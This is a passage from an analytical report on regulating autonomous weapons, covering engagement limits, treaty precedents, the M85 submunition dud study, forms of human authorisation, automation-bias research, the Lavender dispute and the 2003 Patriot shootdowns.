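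Each limit acts on a different part of the formula. The target type affects the chance of misclassification and the number of lookalikes, since fewer things resemble a tank than resemble a truck. The area affects the density of lookalikes, and a boundary can also restrict the ground searched. Cutting the duration to 15 minutes reduces the area searched to 25 square kilometres and the expected number of wrong engagements to 0.125, an average of one every eight missions.

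The formula doesn't include a cap on engagements, so working out a cap's effect requires the probability of each outcome. If lookalikes are scattered at random and the weapon's errors are independent, the number of wrong engagements follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare independent events. With an average of λ, the chance of exactly k wrong engagements is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. For the one-hour mission, where λ is 0.5, the chance of no wrong engagements is about 61%, of exactly one 30%, and of two or more 9%. A cap of two therefore changes the outcome only in the rare missions that would otherwise have three or more.

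Suppose the 1% figure was wrong, and a local make of truck raises the true error rate to 20%. The table compares the two cases, assuming no real targets use up the cap.

| Limits | Expected wrong engagements at 1% error | Expected wrong engagements at 20% error | Most that can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, no cap | 0.500 | 10 | All the ammunition |
| 15 minutes, no cap | 0.125 | 2.5 | All the ammunition |
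| One hour, cap of two | 0.484 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 15 minutes, cap of two | 0.125 | 1.6 | 2 |

When the weapon works as advertised, the shorter time cuts the average number of wrong engagements by three quarters, and the cap hardly changes it. The shorter time still reduces the average in proportion if the weapon works much worse than advertised, but it doesn't set a maximum. The cap keeps wrong engagements at two or fewer even if the estimated error rate is wrong.

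A shorter time limit also reduces the number of real targets the weapon finds, which the table does not show. If real targets are scattered over the same ground, a weapon that searches for a quarter of the time finds about a quarter of them, so the share of strikes that are wrong stays the same. Choosing better target types and areas can reduce that share. Shorter missions mostly reduce the scale of the operation, though they also keep the planners' information more current.

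Commanders could misuse these averages to argue that a mission is lawful. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the user must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful. An expected 0.5 wrong engagements means roughly a 39% chance of at least one. A commander who knew this, and that the lookalikes were civilian trucks, could hardly claim that a strike on one was unforeseeable. The calculation is better suited to ruling missions out and comparing limits.

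#### Repeated looks and shared errors

The formula assumes that the weapon sees each object once, but a loitering weapon may see the same object many times. If the same weapon is confined to a box of 20 square kilometres containing 10 lookalikes, it can cover the box five times in an hour. If each look has an independent 1% chance of error, each lookalike has a 4.9% chance of triggering a strike during that hour, and the expected number of wrong engagements is about 0.49. Confining the weapon to the small box therefore barely reduces the expected number of wrong engagements. After ten hours and fifty looks, the weapon would have struck about four of the ten lookalikes.

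The result is quite different if errors depend on the object rather than on each look. If, say, 1% of trucks carry a load that makes them resemble a rocket launcher from every angle, the weapon will misidentify a given truck on the first pass or never. The expected number of misidentified trucks in the box then stays at 0.1 however long the weapon circles. Quoting a 1% error rate without saying whether it applies to each look or each object therefore leaves the expected number of errors in the first hour uncertain by a factor of five.

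As a safeguard, a designer could require three matches in a row before the weapon fires. If each look has a one in a hundred chance of a false match and the errors are independent, the chance of three false matches in a row is one in a million. If an object mistaken for a target once is mistaken every time, the chance stays at one in a hundred. Real errors are probably somewhere in between, which makes the one-in-a-million figure very optimistic.

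Errors can also be common to a whole mission. A classifier might make no mistakes in 99 missions out of 100, but in the remaining one mistake every lookalike for a target because of snow or an unfamiliar vehicle. The average error rate would still be 1%, and the expected number of wrong engagements would still be 0.5 per mission, but all of the wrong engagements, about 50, would happen in one mission. A cap of two would then reduce the average from 0.5 to 0.02, a much bigger improvement than cutting the time to 15 minutes. A cap therefore affects mainly the worst case, and the other limits mainly the average, only when errors are independent.

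Weapons that run the same software in the same weather tend to fail together. If 50 of them are in the air and each is limited to two engagements, they could still make 100 wrong engagements. This is an argument for capping engagements across the whole operation as well as for each weapon.

### Numbers in existing treaties

States first agreed on limits of this sort in 1907. The eighth Hague Convention of that year, as published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored naval contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must do so when they miss their target.

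In modern terms, the convention's rule for drifting mines is a time limit, its rule for anchored mines is an area limit, and its rule for torpedoes resembles a limit of one engagement. All three rules take effect when the user loses control of the weapon or its effects. The convention also restricts the type of target by forbidding the laying of contact mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping.

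The convention had large gaps. It applied only if every state in a war was a party, and states without suitable mines promised only to convert their stocks "as soon as possible". *1907 Hague Convention VIII* reports that it has not strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's presence without contact. But the article concludes that the convention influenced customary law. Its history suggests that a precise numerical limit can outlast the treaty that contains it, and that drafters should define weapons by what they do rather than by how the trigger works.

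The CCW mines protocol is more exact. The United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, a treaty-status page, lists 106 parties and gives 3 December 1998 as the date it took effect. For anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver, its technical annex sets two requirements:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

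If a force scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain intact after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the back-up, self-deactivation, must work in 99% of those cases, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The back-up is deliberately simple and doesn't need to be triggered at a set time. The protocol defines it as the irreversible exhaustion of a component, such as a battery, that the mine needs to operate.

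The same standard applies to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside fenced and monitored areas. As an exception, a force may leave mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees unfenced for up to 72 hours if they are immediately beside the unit that laid them and soldiers keep civilians away. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentages and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". States could postpone the self-destruction and deactivation requirements for older mines by up to nine years.

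These standards cover how manufacturers design and build the mines, but do not specify what happens if mines perform worse in the field. Most states soon decided that the standards were not enough to protect civilians, and in 1997 they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. The ICRC cites that ban as a precedent for banning autonomous weapons that target people.

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) comes closest to regulating an autonomous weapon by number. A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that releases smaller explosive charges, called submunitions, over an area. The convention bans these weapons, but its definition leaves out a munition that has all of the following features:

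- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

This kind of submunition selects its own target, using a sensor to find a vehicle below and then firing at it. The first and third features together limit each munition to nine engagements. The ICRC notes that legal commentators read the word "object" as referring to vehicles and equipment, not people. But the convention sets no standard for how reliably the sensor must tell an armoured vehicle from a bus, and no limit on how many munitions a force may fire at once. It also sets no maximum failure rate, although several states had wanted one. Experience with one submunition helps explain why a failure rate is hard to put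 in a treaty.

### What the M85 did in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli submunition about the size of a small drinks can, and a typical artillery shell carries 49 of them. It does not look for targets and isn't an autonomous weapon. It should explode on hitting the ground, and if it doesn't, a burning delay element should destroy it shortly afterwards, which serves as a time limit. If that also fails, the dud may kill whoever disturbs it years later. The M85 is therefore a good test of whether a limit that works on a firing range also works in a war.

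King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, studied it while states were negotiating the cluster munitions treaty. King is a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum worked for Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears unexploded weapons. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work. Norway and Norwegian People's Aid argued against exempting submunitions just because they had a self-destruct device, so the authors had an interest in the result, but they describe their methods in unusual detail.

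Many governments regarded the M85 as the best of its kind and quoted a failure rate below 1%. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. At that rate, the 102,802 they fired would have left about 760 duds. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four. That implies a failure rate of 4–8%, or 4,000 to 8,000 duds, but nobody kept the systematic records needed to confirm it.

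The researchers found better evidence in Lebanon. After the 2006 war, they looked for places where Israel had fired the M85 and closely examined six. At three of these, they found enough evidence to calculate the failure rate.

| Source of the figure | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| British assumption, Iraq 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian firing tests, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Lebanon, first site | at least 9.6% |
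| Lebanon, second site | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, third site | 12.2% |

The measured rates were roughly nine to eleven times the Norwegian test result. At another site, the team found at least 20 duds in an area of 50 by 50 metres. If the failure rate had been 1%, Israeli gunners would have had to land about 40 shells there to leave that many duds, and there was no sign of such a bombardment.

Three sites are a small sample, and clearance teams had reported them because they contained duds. A site where every M85 exploded would not have been reported, so the true average for Lebanon may be lower. Another clearance group estimated 1.5–3% at a different site after a quick inspection, though it expected a full search to find more. But King and colleagues left out duds from shells that failed to open properly, which are just as dangerous to a farmer. One of the sites alone had 43 of these. Their conclusion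 that the rate in combat was often far above 1% seems safe, and they did not claim that 10% was the average for the whole war.

Difficult conditions don't explain the gap. The M85s were fairly new, professional soldiers fired them under little stress, and most landed on hard ground with little vegetation. Soft ground, old stocks or badly trained crews would probably have produced more duds.

The Norwegian tests showed very little about the self-destruct device. Of 9,408 M85s, all but 104 exploded, but nearly all did so on impact with the hard surface of the range. The device caused only 26 of the explosions and failed in another 9 cases, so it worked in about three out of four of its 35 trials. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 60% to over 85%. Without the device, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

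The other 95 duds had never armed. On the M85, a small slide has to move into position before either the impact fuze or the self-destruct device can work. If a collision, damage during ejection or too much spin jams the slide, both fail together. This is another shared error, so multiplying the two failure rates as if the mechanisms were independent would give a combined rate that is far too low. In the Norwegian tests, stronger propellant charges made the shells spin faster and increased the failure rate to 1.47%. Guns with longer barrels can use even stronger charges than those tested.

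Some manufacturers and governments preferred to count only armed duds as "hazardous", which gave the M85 a hazardous dud rate as low as 0.06%. King and colleagues rejected the distinction. When Norwegian researchers handled unarmed duds roughly, including up to half an hour in a cement mixer, many exploded, which surprised the scientists who designed the trial. A treaty that sets a maximum failure rate therefore also has to define failure, or a manufacturer can choose a definition that lets its weapon pass.

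The M85 still failed less often than older American submunitions. Human Rights Watch reports that the M77 failed 5–23% of the time in tests, and Norwegian People's Aid estimates in *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* that the M42 and M46 fail at least 20% of the time in practice. King and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement came from the self-destruct device and how much from better manufacturing or newer stocks.

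Even a low failure rate can leave many duds when enough submunitions are fired. Clearance officials estimate that around four million submunitions were fired into Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* points out that even a 1% failure rate would have left about 40,000 duds. Similarly, a rule that limits an autonomous weapon's misclassification rate could still allow many wrong engagements if it doesn't also cap the total number of engagements.

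Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* credits the M85 study with a pivotal role in the negotiations. The convention's exemption depends on features that an inspector can largely check by examining the weapon, such as the number and weight of the submunitions, rather than on a failure rate that could only be tested in war. Norwegian People's Aid also maintains that no submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat and that no newer technology has disproved the study's findings. The Lebanese evidence supports this for the M85 and similar mechanical fuzes, but is much less informative about the larger, sensor-equipped submunitions that the convention allows, which have electronic self-destruction and a separate means of deactivation. King and colleagues left those weapons out of their study, and noted that firing enough of them to measure a failure rate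 properly would be prohibitively expensive.

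## Approving each target, vetoing, and approving in advance

Limits on targets, area, time and number restrict what a weapon may hit once it has permission to fire, but someone still has to give that permission. They can approve each target separately, let the weapon proceed unless they veto the strike within a set time, or approve in advance any target that meets stated conditions. One weapon may allow all three, as the Phalanx roughly does with its manual and automatic modes.

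### What the person knows, and when permission should end

Operators know the most when they approve each target individually. They can see a particular object and its surroundings on the screen, and ideally they have some reason beyond the software's label to think it is an enemy. But they approve what they see at that moment. A missile flying 30 km at 300 metres per second arrives 100 seconds later. By then a car at 50 km/h has covered 1.4 km, and someone could have walked to the target from a house 140 metres away.

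The approval should therefore cover one engagement and end early if the weapon loses track of the object, because the next object it detects may be a different one. It also needs a time limit, which depends on how quickly the scene changes. Suppose civilian vehicles reach the target at random, one an hour on average. The chance that at least one has arrived t hours after the operator looked is 1 − e^(−t), which is 8% after five minutes and 63% after an hour. A commander willing to accept a 5% chance would set the limit at about three minutes. On a desert track that averages one vehicle a day, the limit for the same chance would be about 74 minutes.

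With a veto, the system announces a target and fires when a countdown ends, unless the operator stops it. The operator may see the same information as one who must approve each target, but here doing nothing leads to a strike. An operator who does nothing may agree with the choice, be looking at another screen, or be waiting for a frozen display to recover. Inaction counts as permission only because someone decided beforehand that it should, so a veto always depends on approval given in advance. One safeguard comes from railways, where a train brakes unless the driver regularly presses a pedal or button. Permission to fire could likewise lapse unless the operator has recently confirmed that they are watching.

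Someone who approves in advance knows the least about any particular target, which may not even be in the area yet. They know the conditions they set, the intelligence about the area, and how the weapon performed in tests. Almost everything else can change afterwards. The limits on time, area and number restrict how long the permission lasts, but it should also end when a fact the approver relied on stops being true, for example because a ceasefire begins or an aid convoy is given a route through the area. It should probably also end when the approver goes off duty, since the officer taking over has not yet made their own judgment. Under the 2012 version of the US directive, as Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, a weapon that can't complete engagements in line with the operator's intentions should also stop or ask for further input.

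After news such as a ceasefire, someone can withdraw a weapon's permission to attack only if they can still communicate with it. Otherwise, only the end points set before launch will apply.

### Rules of engagement and air-defence orders

Armed forces already have different levels of permission to fire. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in a US handbook for military lawyers, describes two grounds for using force. The first is conduct, when someone attacks or shows hostile intent by threatening imminent force. The second is status. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, units may engage its members without waiting for them to act, unless they are surrendering or are out of action through sickness or wounds.

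Declaring a force hostile in effect approves a whole class of targets in advance. A target profile is much easier to build from status than from conduct, but the exception for surrender still depends on conduct.

According to the handbook, generally only the president, the defence secretary or the most senior operational commanders may change the rules to unlock a restricted weapon or tactic. Lower commanders may only add restrictions, which can never remove a unit commander's right and duty to defend the unit. A similar rule would suit autonomous weapons, letting an operator shrink the permitted area on the spot but not enlarge it.

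Soldiers carry summaries of the rules on pocket cards, and outdated cards are a known problem. The handbook suggests printing an "as of" date on every card, or changing the card's colour when the rules change and destroying the old cards. A permission stored in a weapon's memory can also become outdated, so it needs a date too.

Air-defence units use a simpler scale, which sets how sure a crew must be before it fires:

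- **Weapons hold:** fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- **Weapons tight:** fire only at targets positively identified as hostile.
- **Weapons free:** fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

A crew under "tight" must not fire at an approaching aircraft that nobody can identify, while a crew under "free" may shoot it down. A broken transponder on a friendly aircraft is therefore harmless under "tight" but could be fatal under "free". Neither order protects a friendly aircraft that the system misidentifies as hostile, as happened when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

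These orders don't correspond exactly to the three forms of authorisation, because a crew under "free" may still choose each target by hand. But if the crew puts its launcher in automatic mode, "free" becomes advance approval to shoot at everything not identified as friendly. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the area air defence commander may delegate control of these orders to the tactical level, within limits that depend on the threat and the complexity of the engagements. Separate fire control orders apply to particular engagements. In the usual definitions, "cease engagement" stops further action against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop those missiles too, if the equipment allows it.

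### How much time a veto allows

Against an incoming missile, the time available is simple to estimate:

time for a veto = (detection range ÷ missile speed) − time to classify − time to intercept

A ship's radar can't see a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon, roughly 27 km away for a radar 20 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the water. In this example, the system needs 10 seconds to classify the missile and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it. Allowing for a second shot adds 20 seconds, 5 to see that the first has missed and 15 for the next interceptor. The figures are illustrative, but the speeds are typical of missiles that fly a little below the speed of sound and of those that fly at two to three times that speed.

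| | Slow missile (300 m/s) | Fast missile (900 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 90 s | 30 s |
| Time for a veto, one shot | 65 s | 5 s |
| Time for a veto, keeping a second shot in reserve | 45 s | None (15 s too late) |

The fast missile travels three times as fast as the slow one but leaves only a thirteenth of the time for a veto, 5 seconds instead of 65, because classification and interception take the same time for both. In those five seconds, an operator has to notice the alert, understand it, decide and press a button. They could perhaps stop a shot at something they already doubted, but they wouldn't have time to investigate. If four slow missiles arrive together, the operator has about 16 seconds for each.

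Detecting the missile earlier would give a person much more time to decide. A radar on an aircraft that picked up the fast missile at 100 km would leave 86 seconds instead of 5. So when a navy says that a person has no time to decide, the lack of time is partly a result of where the navy has put its sensors.

Approving a target takes an operator as long as deciding whether to veto it. If the operator runs out of time, the gun fires under a veto system, but when approval is required it doesn't fire and the missile gets through.

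### How people respond to a machine's advice

An operator who has time to refuse may not use it. Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice, which leads people to rely on it instead of checking. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it in a military setting with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

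In each round, participants first gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, or that it was still undergoing both. The researchers also randomised whether the advice was correct.

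Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

The curve is plausible, but the differences are modest. The study is also better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much, because switching isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the 5 practice rounds, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice.

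In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) reported a study more relevant to weapons. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They tested for automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its recommendation in an estimated 8.3% of answers, compared with 18.2% in the public sample.

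These rates probably understate how persuasive the bad advice was, because they include rounds in which the participant had no correct answer to abandon. During practice, the cadets got 77% right and the public sample 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

The study can't establish that military training caused the difference. The cadets were volunteers, they were better at the task, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when many more people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of being a cadet from that of taking part in 2025. They acknowledge that they can't prove what caused the difference.

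The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been thoroughly tested. In the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues, by contrast, the stated accuracy of the system made no significant difference to the human teams. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good calibration, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong whichever description the cadets were given. Trusting a tested system more is reasonable only if the tests predict how it performs in the field, which the tests of the M85 failed to do.

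The paper's other finding is harder to interpret. In both groups, it classes about 45% of the easier rounds with AI advice as "algorithm aversion", meaning that the participant rejected correct advice. Only about half of the advice was correct, so this would mean that participants rejected about nine-tenths of the correct advice. The count presumably includes many rounds in which the participant already had the right answer.

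In both experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An operator at a weapon console often sees the software's label first, which probably makes independent judgement harder. An armed force could copy the experiments by having operators record their own identification before the system shows its label, though this would add a few seconds.

Neither experiment tested a veto. Kahn and colleagues measured how often people accept wrong advice. Letting a bad strike go ahead is closer to failing to act when nothing prompts you, which they did not measure. They cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. If that holds for weapon operators, some may fail to veto a doubtful strike that they would have refused to approve.

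### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about rushed approvals comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. One source told Abraham that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", according to the excerpt in Longreads (2024). The source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

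+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up to its investigation, says officers knew Lavender misidentified people in about 10% of cases. It also makes clear that the systems involved were not fully autonomous weapons. The officers were anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their accounts.

The Israeli military (IDF) denied the central claim in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target. The IDF did not say in the statement how long these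 examinations and assessments took.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, noticed the same gap and suggested that both accounts could be true, because the military may have described how the process should work and the officers how it did work. A former military lawyer replied in the comments that Elliott had misunderstood targeting procedures and trusted unnamed sources too much.

A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, gives different times, with analysts taking anywhere from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings and other sites. But it also reports that at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier told the Post that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without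 corroborating Lavender's output, and another source said that at times the only check was that the target was male.

Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's reporting when they call the claim about seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". Their judgement seems fair if the claim is that 20 seconds was the norm across the army, but it's less convincing as a defence of the process, since the same reporting describes some attacks with no corroboration. The 20 seconds may also refer to the final sign-off, and the minutes or hours to the analysis before it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders can't settle the facts without access to the military's systems.

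Lavender's list reportedly reached 37,000 people, though these were potential targets, not strikes. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre. If all of them did nothing but vet that list for eight hours a day, they would need 77 days at five hours per name, less than one day at three minutes, and about 41 minutes at 20 seconds.

At the reported 10% error rate, the list would have contained about 3,700 people whom Lavender had wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would remove hardly any of them if nearly everyone on the list was a man. Such a check would barely change the ratio in the earlier formula for correct and wrong strikes, whether it took 20 seconds or an hour.

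### What makes approval more than a formality

Extra time helps only if the operator gets new information. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. A panel explaining why the software chose a target may therefore help less than a live picture from another sensor.

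Independent checks can greatly reduce the proportion of strikes that are wrong. Suppose a check passes 95% of real targets and 20% of false ones. One check multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong strikes by 4.75, and two independent checks multiply it by about 22.6. Cutting two checks to one would therefore leave nearly five times as many wrong strikes for each correct one. The second check adds much less if both rely on the same phone record or the same informant.

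Approvers also need to know where a recommendation came from. According to the Post, senior Israeli commanders could not see whether an item in their intelligence reports came from an algorithm or from people, and a former official doubted that the person who wrote the report always knew. A commander in that position can't be more careful with the algorithm's output.

The arithmetic for Lavender shows how quickly workload uses up the time available for review. One remedy is to set a minimum review time per target and let that limit the number of strikes. Commanders under pressure usually fix the number of strikes instead, so the review time per target depends on how many strikes they want.

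Training has to account for people's tendency to trust reliable machines too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has had no practice at refusing one. If the operator approved all 500, no one can tell from the record alone whether the software was right every time or the operator had stopped checking. An armed force could test whether operators are checking by mixing known false targets into exercises and counting how many they catch.

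None of this helps an operator who isn't really free to refuse. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports the Guardian's interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described constant pressure and shouted demands for more targets. An operator in that system has good reason to approve when in doubt, because refusing a real target immediately shows up as fewer strikes, while approving a false one may never come to light, particularly if nobody examines the site afterwards. According to RUSI, +972's investigation claims that the army stopped such assessments for junior militants.

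Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's standing procedures have staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation rather than from operator bias, so better operator training won't fix them.

### Advance approval against missiles and on land

The case for advance approval is strongest for ships facing fast missiles. Five seconds is too short for a useful check, and a crew that hesitates may die. Very few civilian objects fly towards a warship at 900 metres per second just above the waves, so speed and course largely distinguish targets from everything else. The crew is also on board, can see the surrounding traffic, and can return the system to manual mode when the danger passes. In these conditions, permission to engage everything the program treats as a threat can be fairly narrow.

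Whether approving in advance is the only workable form depends on the missile. A single slow missile leaves about a minute, which is enough time for a veto and perhaps for an approval. A navy could reserve automatic mode for fast missiles and salvos, but the enemy chooses when to attack, and a crew that waits to see what is coming before it switches modes has less time left to respond. A ship that expects an attack therefore has good reason to switch early. Deciding how soon to switch back is harder.

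Much of this reasoning fails for a weapon that hunts vehicles on land. A parked tank isn't approaching anyone, so the formula sets no deadline. The commander may still be in a hurry, because the tank could drive away or the drone's battery could run down, but a delay usually results in a missed target. An artillery piece that escapes can go on to shell people, though that harm is less certain and less immediate than the harm from a missile seconds from a ship.

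Vehicles are also much harder to identify by speed and course, since military and civilian trucks use the same roads at the same speeds. The permission tends to last longer, perhaps hours instead of minutes, and whoever gave it may be far away. If the reports about Lavender are right, much of the hurry came from demand for more targets, which commanders can control, unlike an incoming missile.

Hepworth and colleagues offer a reply. Their idea of meaningful human command draws on mission command, in which subordinates decide how to carry out the commander's intent. Commanders have given soldiers this kind of advance permission for well over a century, on land and near civilians. But a soldier with permission to attack a truck can see children climbing out of it and hold fire. Mission command depends on such initiative, along with trust and a shared understanding of the task. Hepworth and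 colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of these principles.

Some land systems are exceptions, including those that protect tanks from incoming rockets. A rocket fired from 300 metres away at 300 metres per second arrives in one second, so nobody could approve or veto the response, and advance approval is as necessary as it is at sea. The rocket is also easy to tell from civilian objects. The risk is to people standing near the tank when the system fires. A crew can order its own infantry to keep clear but can't count on the residents of a street to do so, so the main safeguard for residents is the choice of where to switch the system on.

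## Accidents in which automated weapons hit the wrong target

The Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator approves each target, and an automatic mode like the Phalanx's. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, apparently one in each mode, killing three aircrew.

### The British Tornado

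On the night of 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait, where a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's computer marked it as a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile heading straight for the battery. The system also sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

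The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry, which found eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the airspace. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

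The crew broke no rules. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, put more weight on the aircraft's role. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that CENTCOM's investigators attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that an IFF reply would have prevented the strike. But the British list is the better guide to prevention, because some transponders will always fail in a large air campaign.

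Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the Patriot was in a mode that required human approval, and that three independent safeguards failed: the computer's identification, the IFF and the operator. The safeguards seem less independent than this suggests, because one faulty transponder weakened all three. The computer treated the missing IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then relied on the computer's symbol and the same missing reply.

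### The F/A-18 and the order to make launchers ready

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest public account of the second shootdown. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human factors in both incidents. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but standby acted as an interlock that prevented firing until someone returned a launcher to ready.

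On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only that the batteries prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know about the automatic mode or had forgotten it. When the interceptor switched on its seeker, it detected and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

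On this account, the director's order to prepare removed the only barrier between a false detection and a launch, and nobody decided to engage a target.

Official publications support only parts of this story. In the public summary of its classified report, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory body, describes the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" but doesn't mention the order. It also warns that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. In its own summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, CENTCOM blamed two batteries for misidentifying the jet as a missile and soldiers for violating launch procedures, but didn't explain either point. Scharre's account nearly matches Hawley's, but he cites correspondence with Hawley, so it is not independent confirmation.

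The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. The Defense Science Board and CENTCOM describe a real aircraft that the system misclassified as a missile, as does an earlier Army report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). In the 2017 account, the track was false and the F/A-18 happened to be nearby. Better classification might correct the first kind of error, but for the second, the battery would need another sensor to confirm that anything was there.

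The account of the launcher order is credible, since Hawley's team had read documents from the official inquiries and the account fits the Board's description of the protocol. But its main source is one well-informed person who was not at the scene.

An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thought this recommendation relied on hindsight, because the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a CENTCOM spokeswoman as saying that no disciplinary action was warranted.

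The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this in effect removed them from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to request approval. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### Few missiles among thousands of friendly flights

The Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board counts nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, of which eight succeeded and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile.

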